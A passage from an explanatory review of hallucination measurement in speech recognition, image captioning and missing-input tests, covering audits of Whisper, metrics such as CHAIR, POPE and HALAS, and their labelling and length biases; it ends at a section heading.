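Koenecke and colleagues made invented speech widely known in 2024 by checking Whisper's transcripts of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Some speakers have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and others form a comparison group. According to Zolkepli's summary, the study covered more than 13,000 clips, and about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers classed 38% of these, or about one in 260 transcripts overall, as harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people or implied a false authority.

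In one of Koenecke and colleagues' examples, the speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added text about a "terror knife" and the killing of "a number of people". In another, someone described falling ill with "viral something", and Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Whisper invented speech more often for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

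The same five researchers returned to AphasiaBank in a broader audit. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial services and argued that audits should report a hallucination rate beside WER. They collected the transcripts in October 2023, so the results describe older systems. For Whisper they were:

| | Speakers with aphasia | Speakers without aphasia |
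|---|---|---|
| Segments | 4,342 | 1,843 |
| WER | 14% | 6% |
| Segments with confirmed hallucinations | 53 | 3 |
| Share of segments | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Whisper's word error rate (WER) was a little over twice as high for speakers with aphasia, but its hallucination rate was about seven times as high. An audit that reported only WER would have understated the disparity. Pauses and background noise explain only part of the disparity. In a regression that controlled for these and several other factors, the odds of a hallucination were still about 4.5 times as high for a speaker with aphasia. That estimate is based on only 56 cases, and the data are consistent with anything from about two to nine times.

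The overall rate of 0.9% is a minimum, because nobody listened to all 6,185 segments. Mei and colleagues first scored every transcript against its reference using several automatic measures, including the insertion rate, and kept the 1,198 with the most extreme scores. They read these for signs of hallucination, such as a switch of language or a phrase that continued after the speaker's sentence ended. When they found one, they listened to the audio to rule out a mishearing.

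This procedure finds blatant inventions more easily than subtle ones. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 35 contained text in another language and 16 contained video captions or website text. Only two plausibly extended the speaker's sentence. Plausible additions may be that rare, but a short one in a long, otherwise accurate transcript would not have produced an extreme score. Segments from speakers without aphasia averaged 100 words, compared with 27 for speakers with aphasia, so the search probably missed more inventions in the comparison group, and the true gap may be smaller than sevenfold.

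Mei and colleagues also altered 241 of the recordings in seven ways and transcribed them again with Whisper. They found hallucinations in 7.8% of the 1,928 transcripts, which included those of the unaltered recordings. Only two changes clearly raised the rate: adding loud noise throughout the recording and cutting it off mid-sentence. Frieske and Shi had found that noise at the start triggered the most hallucinations, so the best trigger seems to depend on the model or the recordings. When the audio stopped early, Whisper tended to continue the sentence with one or two plausible words, a kind of addition that the main search hardly ever found.

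The audit found no hallucinations from the other five services, but the researchers only spot-checked them. Later work found hallucinations in every recogniser tested, so the problem is not limited to Whisper.

Recordings on which an older model failed are also a weak test of a new one. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) introduced a version of Whisper that gives precise word timings. The new model produced no harmful hallucinations on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though it looped on ten of them. If those were the recordings on which the original Whisper had failed, a different model could do well on them and fail on others. On a later set of difficult clips, chosen without favouring any one model, annotators found hallucinations in 21.4% of CrisperWhisper's transcripts.

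### Labels from a language model

Listening takes a lot of time, so Atwany and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, as the judge. It receives the reference transcript and the recogniser's output, along with two examples of each label, and answers "hallucination error", "non-hallucination" or "no error". The hallucination error rate (HER) is

HER = clips labelled as hallucination / all clips

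A clip counts once whether it contains one invented word or fifty.

They tested 20 recognisers on 1,000 clips from each of several datasets. On SLUE-VoxCeleb, a set of conversational speech, a version of wav2vec2 and SeamlessM4T-large had similar WERs, at 43.4% and 44.0%. But the judge found almost four times as many hallucinations from SeamlessM4T, which had an HER of 23.5% compared with 6.2% for wav2vec2. A plausible reason is that SeamlessM4T, like Whisper, has a decoder that generates text word by word, while wav2vec2 does not.

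WER and HER can also rank two systems in opposite orders. On meeting recordings, Whisper-large had a lower WER than a compact model derived from Whisper (22.6% against 24.2%) but a higher HER (12.9% against 8.0%).

The judge's hallucination label does not quite match fabrication. Atwany and colleagues describe hallucinated text as departing from the speech "phonetically or semantically", which is broad enough to include transcribing "take the medication" as "skip the medication", a contradiction that could be a mishearing. They label loops separately only in a more detailed version of the scheme. The published rates come from the three-label version, in which a transcript that ends by repeating "the oldest" over and over counts as a hallucination.

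To check GPT-4o mini's judgments, 20 annotators reviewed 500 transcripts, with two annotators per transcript. Agreement was 0.71 between annotators, 0.60 between GPT-4o mini and a human, and 0.78 between GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two models agreed with each other more than GPT-4o mini agreed with a human, so agreement between two language models is poor evidence that either is right.

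These scores come from a sample that contained only transcripts with a WER above 60, so they don't show how reliable the judge is on a nearly correct transcript with one invented phrase. It is also unclear how 0.60 compares with agreement scores from other studies. Atwany and colleagues call the scores raw agreement, meaning that they do not correct for chance, but they report a score of 0.00 between a human and Frieske and Shi's thresholds. As raw agreement, that would mean the two disagreed on every transcript.

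### Four scores instead of one rate

Koudounas and colleagues avoid a judge and a single rate altogether. Besides the lexical score, which weights word errors, their SHALLOW benchmark has three others:

- The phonetic score measures how different the output would sound from the reference, using simplified spellings that stand for pronunciation.
- The morphological score combines changes in sentence structure with errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation.
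- The semantic score measures changes in meaning, with a quarter of the weight on short stretches of words and three quarters on the whole utterance.

The profile can distinguish models with nearly the same WER. Averaged over the test sets, Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Canary had WERs of 14.20% and 14.26%. Canary had a lower lexical error score (5.43 against 6.74), while Whisper had a slightly lower semantic error score (14.74 against 14.98).

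The semantic score is also good at finding dangerous errors. When "I can not rotate my neck" became "I can rotate my neck", the WER was only 16% and the lexical score 3.33, but the semantic score was 60.79 out of 100. However, dropping "not" is an omission rather than a fabrication, and the semantic score rises just as much when "cut" is misheard as "cat". SHALLOW therefore describes how a transcript went wrong and how much the meaning changed, but none of its four scores is a fabrication rate.

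The scores also overlap most where recognition is good. At a WER of about 10%, the correlations between them range from 0.67 to 0.94. They differ more at high WERs, and at 90% the lexical and semantic scores are negatively correlated (−0.45). The four scores may therefore add little to WER for a recogniser that is usually accurate but occasionally invents a sentence.

### Marking the invented words

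HALAS comes closest of these measures to a direct count of fabrication, because people marked the words that have no phonetic correspondence with the audio. Barański and colleagues split 119 hours of recorded earnings calls into 57,390 segments and transcribed them with seven recognisers. They compared every pair of transcripts and picked segments on which the recognisers disagreed most, since disagreement suggests difficult audio. The final dataset has 3,611 segments.

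The annotators did not rely on the reference transcripts supplied with the recordings. They often found errors in the transcripts, which the arbitrator had to correct. A judge that sees only text would have treated those errors as correct.

| Recogniser | Segments with hallucinations | Segments with loops | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 0.6% | 41.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 0.5% | 31.5% |
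| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 0.9% | 37.3% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 3.1% | 110.5% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 0.9% | 48.5% |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 33.7% | 0.2% | 42.9% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 1.3% | 74.2% |

Canary-1B-Flash has by far the highest WER but hallucinated in fewer segments than Canary-1B. It also looped the most, and a few long loops can add many insertions. CrisperWhisper has a higher WER than Whisper large-v3 and a slightly lower hallucination rate.

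Barański and colleagues chose the segments because they were difficult and kept only about 6% of the total, so these figures are not deployment rates. They can still be used to calculate a rough minimum for the full set of calls. Annotators marked an invention or a loop in 858 of Whisper large-v3's transcripts, which is 1.5% of all 57,390 segments even if every other segment was clean. The same calculation gives between 1.3% and 2.6% for the seven recognisers. These minimums are in the region of the 1% that Koenecke and colleagues found in very different recordings.

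On average, a recogniser's ten most frequent phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations, and "you", "thank you" and "okay" were among the most common. These phrases resemble those invented from non-speech audio, although the hallucination rates differ. Many of the hallucinations were harmless, but GPT-4o mini graded more than a quarter of each recogniser's as severe, meaning they changed or contradicted what the speaker meant.

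HALAS can also be used to test how well simpler measures substitute for human labels. The WERs of transcripts with and without hallucinations overlap heavily. Some hallucinated transcripts had a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen, and only very long inventions stood out. Barański and colleagues summarise each measure by its AUC, the probability that a random hallucinated transcript scores worse than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Most measures, including WER and the insertion rate, scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and the best reached 0.81. Many of the inventions in HALAS read just like correct speech, and perplexity, which Frieske and Shi used to check for fluent text, scored no higher than 0.62.

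### Automatic detectors

Better detectors would let researchers measure invented speech with less listening. The HALAS team tested several on Whisper large-v3's transcripts and described more in a companion study, *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026). Some detectors compare the transcript with a reference. Others examine the internal numbers that Whisper's decoder computes while generating the text, and need no reference.

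In the table, precision is the share of flagged transcripts that annotators marked, and recall is the share of marked transcripts that the detector flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Detector | Needs a reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 30.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 50.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| One decoder layer | No | 57.8% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
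| Seven text measures combined | Yes | 48.7% | 64.3% | 55.4% |
| Three decoder layers | No | 53.9% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| Decoder layers, followed through the whole transcript | No | 58.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% |
| Larger set of text measures | Yes | 54.4% | 74.1% | 62.8% |
| Text measures and decoder layers together | Yes | 71.0% | 65.7% | 68.3% |

The first two rows give reason for caution about the hallucination error rate (HER), which relies on the same kind of judge. The published figures imply that annotators had flagged about 15% of these transcripts. GPT-4o mini flagged about twice as many, and seven in ten of its flags were wrong. Gemini flagged about 11%. The same recogniser on the same recordings could therefore have an HER of 11% or more than 30%, depending on the judge. Gemini's accuracy was 84.5%, about the same as that of a detector that never flagged anything.

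More capable judges do better when given examples of what to look for. Gemini 3.0 Flash reached an F1 of 49.3%. Adding the list of phrases that Whisper invents on non-speech audio raised this to 56.2%, and ten labelled examples from HALAS raised it to 58.7%. Without the reference transcript, the F1 fell to 32.8%.

Jasiński and colleagues conclude that the decoder's internal values detect invented speech better than text measures do. They cite an F1 of 65.5%, but that matches their cross-validation result on the training data. In their table, the test-set F1 is 62.1%, slightly below the 62.8% for text measures. The internal detector is still more useful outside the laboratory, where there is no reference transcript. Without one, the text measures reached only 37.7%, and Whisper's built-in confidence scores, which users often rely on to reject bad output, reached 23.6%. However, the internal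 detector requires access to the model's internals.

Detectors also look better on artificial tests. The detector that used three decoder layers had an F1 of 56.1% on HALAS but 77.3% on speech to which researchers had added non-speech sounds.

Together, the text measures, a language model and the internal detector missed 12% of the hallucinations in HALAS. Nearly all of these were single small words, such as "was" or "the", that fit the sentence so well that only the recording shows nobody said them.

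## Counting invented objects in image descriptions

Researchers testing image-captioning software had much the same problem as those testing speech recognisers, because their scores combined invention with every other difference from a human reference. CIDEr, one of the most widely used scores, compares a machine's caption with captions that people wrote for the same picture. It rises with the number of shared words and short phrases, and distinctive phrases count for more. A caption with enough matches can score well even if it mentions something that is not in the picture.

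Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, give the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone. One system correctly wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone". Another wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there is no bench. The caption with the bench had a higher CIDEr score than the correct one, 0.87 compared with 0.54.

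The problem can get worse when engineers train a system to raise its CIDEr score. Using COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, Rohrbach and colleagues compared ordinary training, in which a system learns to predict the next word of human captions, with training directly on CIDEr:

| System | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | Captions with an invented object, ordinary training | Captions with an invented object, trained on CIDEr |
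|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

Among five systems with ordinary training, those with higher CIDEr scores invented objects less often. Training on CIDEr raised the scores of all five, but three of them, including the two best, then invented objects more often. CIDEr was therefore a fair guide to invention among these five until it became the training target. A sixth system learned to write captions that a second network could not tell apart from human ones. Its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but the share of its captions with an invented object also fell, from 10.7% to 8.2%.

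Larger models had a similar problem. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that training VinVL Base on CIDEr raised its CIDEr score on COCO by 11.1 points, while the share of captions with an invented object rose from 10.0% to 10.9%. On pictures of less familiar kinds of object, that share rose from 21.2% to 32.1%, even though the CIDEr score improved there too. OFA Large improved on both measures on COCO but invented objects more often on the less familiar pictures.

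### How CHAIR works

Rohrbach and colleagues devised a direct count of invented objects, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It relies on COCO's annotators, who outlined the objects in each photograph that belong to any of 80 categories. The software works in four steps:

1. It splits the caption into words and makes each one singular.
2. It uses a list of synonyms to map words to the 80 categories, so that "player" counts as a person and "puppy" as a dog. It treats names such as "hot dog" as a unit, to avoid finding a dog in them.
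3. It lists the objects that are really in the picture, which are those that the annotators outlined plus any that the same synonym list finds in the human captions.
4. It marks every object in the machine's caption that is missing from that second list.

The software then computes two rates:

CHAIRi = invented object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

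The caption with the bench mentions three objects: "woman" (a person), "cell phone" and "bench". Only the bench is missing from the picture, so CHAIRi is 1/3, or 33%, and CHAIRs is 100%. The correct caption mentions two objects, both in the picture. For the two captions together, CHAIRi is 1/5, or 20%, and CHAIRs is 1/2, or 50%.

The third step needs both sources because each has gaps. The outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and the human captions leave out many objects. With either source alone, CHAIR would count more objects as invented, many of which are in the image.

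The older scores only weakly predict whether a single caption contains invented objects. Across three systems, Rohrbach and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 to 0.32 between a caption's score and the absence of invented objects. They also asked people to rate captions. CIDEr alone correlated with the ratings at 0.28, and adding CHAIR raised the correlation to 0.32.

### Misreading the picture or completing the sentence

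CHAIR counts absent objects whether the system invented them or misidentified something in the image. In one photograph, a black and white animal lies on the ground, and TopDown called it a cat. CHAIR counts the cat as hallucinated, but TopDown made an ordinary error by misidentifying an animal that was there.

To investigate the causes, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the systems' errors with the predictions of two simpler models. The first received only the picture and estimated the probability that each object was in it. An error's "image consistency" is the probability this model gave to the wrongly named object. The second received only the preceding words of the caption and ranked the possible next words. An error's "language consistency" is 1 divided by the rank of the word that the captioning system chose, so the most likely word scores 1 and the tenth most likely scores 0.1.

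In one example, a system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The picture-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The words-only model ranked "fork" first, so the fork probably came from common word patterns in English captions.

They then removed parts of TopDown one at a time and measured each version. Versions that invented less made errors more like those of the picture-only model and less like those of the words-only model. One system's errors also shifted in the same direction as training went on. The two scores help explain a system's average behaviour, but they cannot sort individual mentions into misreadings and fabrications, because the picture and the words can both make an object likely. Removing the picture is a more direct test of whether a model relies on it.

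### The effect of length

CHAIRs depends heavily on how much a system writes. If each object mention has an independent probability p of being invented, the probability that a caption with n mentions contains at least one invention is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, 18.5% of captions with four mentions contain an invention, compared with 64.2% of captions with twenty. A system that writes the longer captions therefore looks more than three times as bad as one that writes the shorter captions, although both invent objects at the same rate per mention.

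In practice, invented objects are not independent of one another. Rohrbach and colleagues found that an invented cat could lead to an invented chair, and a dog to a frisbee. This clustering puts several inventions in the same caption, which lowers the per-caption rate for a given per-object rate.

Their captions averaged about nine words, and they found no obvious link between average length and invention. Newer models write paragraphs, and there the link is strong. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, had LLaVA-1.5, an open model, describe the same 400 pictures under three length limits (a token is a word or part of one):

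| Limit | Average length | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 49.5 words | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 80 tokens | 60.8 words | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2 words | 51.3% | 17.9% |

The per-object rate rises too, so a larger share of the objects in the later parts of a description must be invented. If the model mentioned objects at a steady rate per word, about 28% of the objects in the text beyond the shortest limit would be invented. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, found the same tendency in 16,000 captions from another model, in which people had marked the inaccurate parts. They suggest that early mistakes lead to later ones, and that models learn to produce a second paragraph whether or not the picture contains enough to fill one.

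Even a small change of prompt can alter caption length enough to reverse a comparison between models. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked an earlier version of LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". Average length rose from 64 words to 91, and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. LLaVA's CHAIRi was lower than MultiModal-GPT's under the first prompt but higher under the second.

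These effects make it risky to compare CHAIR figures from different papers. *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a CHAIRs of 48.3% for LLaVA-1.5, which is within the range that Sandhu and colleagues obtained by changing only the length limit.

### Silence and object recall

Like a silent speech recogniser on recordings without speech, a captioning system that wrote nothing would have a perfect score, with a CHAIRs of 0%. (CHAIRi would be 0/0, which is undefined.) A system can also avoid being marked down by naming only things outside the 80 categories, as Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025), in *OVFact*, point out. CHAIR therefore needs a measure of coverage beside it, and the usual one is object recall:

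object recall = objects in the picture that the caption mentions / all objects in the picture

If the photograph of the woman also showed a handbag, both captions would have a recall of 2/3, because each mentions the woman and the phone. An empty caption would have a recall of zero.

Sandhu and colleagues adjusted the parts of LLaVA-1.5 that seemed most involved in inventing objects. The share of captions with at least one invented object (CHAIRs) fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented (CHAIRi) fell from 15.6% to 9.6%. But the captions also shrank from 61 words to 30, and object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. When they limited both versions to 64 tokens, the adjusted model still had the lower CHAIRs, at 21.5% against 28.0%. It also still wrote much less, so shorter captions may explain part of the improvement.

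*Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting F1 beside CHAIR to distinguish models that invent less from models that merely describe less. But F1 can fall even when a model invents less. If we take 1 − CHAIRi as precision, Sandhu and colleagues' adjustment lowered F1 from about 0.81 to 0.79, although it cut the rate of invented mentions by almost two-fifths. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that covered more and others preferred captions that were correct.

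AMBER, a benchmark in current use, scores hallucination separately from object recall. It has 1,004 pictures, and its annotations include objects that a model might plausibly invent, according to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026). The model is given each picture with the prompt "Describe this image." *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) lists three scores for the descriptions. CHAIR is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated, HAL is the share of descriptions with any hallucination, and COVER is object recall.

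Researchers should not use coverage to measure the rate of invention either. In a common coverage test, a judge checks whether the caption mentions a particular object in the image. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns that a "no" means only that the model left the object out. Wordy models mention more objects, so counting omissions as inventions would make them seem to hallucinate less.

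### Objects outside the list

CHAIR's 80 categories cover few of the objects in a detailed description. Wysoczańska and colleagues marked the objects in 100 long, human-written captions from the DOCCI collection, and CHAIR's word list matched only 2% of them. It matched 28% in another collection with simpler captions. CHAIR therefore misses invented objects outside its categories, such as a nun or a loaf of bread, as *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) shows with one machine-written caption.

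CHAIR also ignores attributes, relations and counts. If the picture shows one blue car, the caption "three red cars" still gets a perfect score. Finding such errors requires checking each claim in the description separately.

CHAIR also counts real objects as invented if no annotator outlined or mentioned them. It can count the colour orange as the fruit, and it ignores expressions of doubt, so "possibly a Frisbee" counts as a Frisbee.

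Petryk and colleagues' measure, ALOHa, replaces the fixed list with a language model, which extracts the objects from the machine's caption and from the human-written ones. It skips objects that the machine's caption marks as uncertain. An object detector adds the objects it finds in the picture to the reference objects. Software then pairs each object in the caption with a different reference object so that the pairs are as similar in meaning as possible. The least similar pair sets the score for the whole caption, so several correct objects cannot make up for an invented one. Naming a wolf in place of a dog lowers the score less than naming a potato.

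Petryk and colleagues tested how often ALOHa and CHAIR identified a wrong object that had replaced a correct one in a caption. On a set of captions they made themselves, with objects beyond COCO's categories, ALOHa identified 45% of the replacements and CHAIR 14%. On a set from earlier work with only COCO objects, CHAIR identified 79% and ALOHa 40%, so CHAIR's fixed list is better for the objects on it. ALOHa can also miss errors because it makes allowance for similar objects. It gave a high score to an electric guitar because the references mentioned an acoustic one.

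OVFact, from Wysoczańska and colleagues at Google DeepMind, needs no human captions. A language model lists the objects in the description, and two vision models look for each one in the picture. Precision is the share of listed objects they find. For recall, the vision models also search the picture for 2,792 kinds of object, and OVFact checks how closely the description matches the objects they find. On captions from four models, OVFact's precision agreed with human judgements 72.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for ALOHa.

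OVFact's vision models often fail to detect small, distant or partly hidden objects. When Wysoczańska and colleagues ran OVFact on the human-written DOCCI captions, it confirmed only 72% of the objects. If those captions are accurate, OVFact would wrongly count about 28% of their objects as invented. It may still be useful for ranking models, but subtracting its precision from one does not give a fabrication rate.

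*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, can find invented details in captions themselves. Each model copies out a long caption and puts tags around the invented words, much as the HALAS annotators marked invented speech.

### Yes-or-no polling

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of parsing captions by asking direct questions. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO pictures and asks six questions about each, in the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three of the objects are present and three are absent. A "yes" to an absent object counts as a hallucination. The test has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

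- The random version picks them at random.
- The popular version picks the objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- The adversarial version picks the objects that most often appear together with those in the picture, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop.

Li and colleagues chose the popular and adversarial objects because models tend to invent common objects. In the captions they studied, roughly half of the invented objects were among COCO's ten most frequent. The choice of objects greatly affects how often a model wrongly says "yes". In *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), InternVL2.5-26B did so for 4% of the random objects, 15% of the popular ones and 24% of the adversarial ones.

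POPE's main score is F1, which can make a model that says "yes" to every question look better than it is. Such a model finds every real object (100% recall) and is right half the time (50% precision), so its F1 is 66.7%. Several of the models that Li and colleagues tested behaved almost exactly like this. LLaVA said "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and had an F1 of 67.0%. Its F1 also hardly changed when the question was reworded. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, but a model that says "yes" to nearly everything will get nearly the same score however the question is worded.

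Polling also measures a different behaviour from free description. When a model gives a false "yes", it accepts an object that the question suggested, whereas in a description it introduces the object itself. Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 pictures and then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was there. It said "no" about 10% of the time, and separate object detectors usually supported that answer. A model can therefore invent an object in a description and still answer correctly when asked about it, so POPE may understate how much models invent in free descriptions.

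### Correcting POPE's labels

POPE takes its answers from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck every label. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, for example, and parsley as broccoli. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Some were wrong because the annotators had missed an object, such as a person in the background. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

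Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. The rankings by F1, averaged over the three versions, changed a great deal:

| Model | Rank, old labels | Rank, new labels | Recall, old and new | False "yes" rate, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 93.5%, 99.0% | 14.4%, 13.9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 86.3%, 95.3% | 5.7%, 5.4% |
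| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 83.1%, 93.4% | 4.3%, 3.9% |

Correcting the labels barely changed the false "yes" rates. InternVL2.5-26B accepted more than three times as many absent objects as InternVL2.5-78B under both sets of labels. The old labels had placed InternVL2.5-26B first because they marked it correct for saying "yes" to objects that were not there and marked the more cautious InternVL2.5-78B wrong for saying "no". Even with the old labels, the false "yes" rate correctly showed which model invented more objects.

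The random version was less robust, and for most models the number of false "yes" answers nearly doubled. In many of the added errors, the model probably misread a look-alike in the picture, such as the scooter. The more recent *SpecLook* (2026) confirms how much the labels matter. Of 234 answers that the original labels marked as wrong, the new labels made 137 right and removed 41 as ambiguous, which left 56 still wrong.

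Correct labels do not make the questions harder, and many models now answer more than 90% of both kinds correctly. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, therefore use CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to choose the absent object that seems most likely to be in each picture. They also pair real objects with false descriptions, such as the wrong colour, which tests some of the attributes that CHAIR ignores. Precision fell by 9% to 23% across the models they tested. Because these questions are chosen to mislead, the results show how easily a model can be led into a false "yes", but will overstate how often it gives one to ordinary questions.

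## Tests that remove or replace the input

Removing the image resolves an ambiguity in CHAIR and POPE, which leave it unclear whether a model misread an object or invented it. If someone asks what fracture an X-ray shows but forgets to attach the X-ray, the model has nothing to misread. Any specific fracture it names is a fabrication, even if the patient has that fracture. Researchers can test a document reader the same way by leaving out the document, or an agent by disabling its search tool. Others use a similar test for speech recognisers, giving them recordings without speech.

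The test is cleanest when the question can be answered only from the input that was removed. Many exam questions about medical images also describe the patient, and a model can sometimes work out the diagnosis from that description. A model that does this without the image has some support for its diagnosis, but none for a claim to have seen the tumour.

### Describing pictures that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, built a missing-input test called Phantom-0. It has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent the questions without pictures and without any hint that a picture was missing. They added "Answer based on the image" to a few that could pass for general questions, such as one about the phase of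 the moon. GPT-5 then judged the responses, and the researchers calculated

mirage rate = 100% − share of responses that mention the missing image or express uncertainty

The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They confidently described absent pictures more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. Gemini-3-Pro reported that a Texas licence plate read "BYR 3342" and that a crowd contained 98 people. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

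The rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models' rates rose to 90–100%. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised them. Models detected the missing picture more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use, but mentioning an attachment removed most of that advantage.

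The formula counts every response as a mirage unless the judge flags it. This could inflate the mirage rate by including safety refusals that don't mention the image. The rate could also come out too low if the judge flags answers like "this may be a hairline fracture" because they sound unsure.

In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, and melanoma and a severe type of heart attack came up often. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the experiment shows what the model invents when misled, not how often it would overlook a missing image without that false statement. Software that records an upload but loses the file could mislead a model in the same way.

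### Right answers without the picture

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established benchmarks with the pictures removed. For each model and benchmark they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

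The mirage rate and the mirage score measure different things. The mirage rate measures how often a model invents a missing picture when it is free to point out that there is none. The mirage score is mostly a measure of the benchmark, since it depends on how often wording, general knowledge or luck is enough to answer the questions. The multiple-choice prompts also told the models that they "MUST select exactly one answer", so a model could not decline without breaking the instructions. A model that always replied "there is no image, but B is most likely" would have a mirage rate of zero but could still have a high mirage score. A model that always invented a picture and answered at random would have a mirage rate of 100% and a low mirage score.

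Random guessing can account for much of a mirage score. The VQA-RAD radiology test consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions, and guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 70% with the images, guessing without them would give it a mirage score of 71% (50/70). Asadi and colleagues think medical benchmarks have high scores partly because models know which conditions are common, but the yes-or-no format probably raised the score on VQA-RAD too.

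The effect is smaller on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options each, but it doesn't disappear. The published counts give these results:

| Model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |

Random choice would get 20% right. Subtracting those 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its mirage score from 71% to 57%.

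The last row also conflicts with one of the paper's main claims, that every model's accuracy without the images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without the images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its gain was also larger than its score without images on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. These counts may come from a separate run with a different prompt, since just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images.

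To test how well a model can answer questions from their wording alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every large multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. However, the model had been trained on questions from the same source, and the radiologists presumably had not. The experiment shows that ReXVQA's questions contain strong patterns, but it does not show that the larger models had learned them.

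To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is gone and ask it to guess, but this check may miss many of them. On all three benchmarks tested, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess than when the image was removed without notice. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the notice in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

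Asadi and colleagues infer that a model uses hidden patterns when it treats an image as present, but not when it treats its answer as a guess. That is possible, but the guessing prompt also told the model to write down its reason, so the instruction to guess was not the only difference between the two prompts. The comparison also covers only one model. If the effect is real, ranking models by accuracy would favor answering as if the image had been seen over reporting that it was missing.

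### Removing the questions that need no picture

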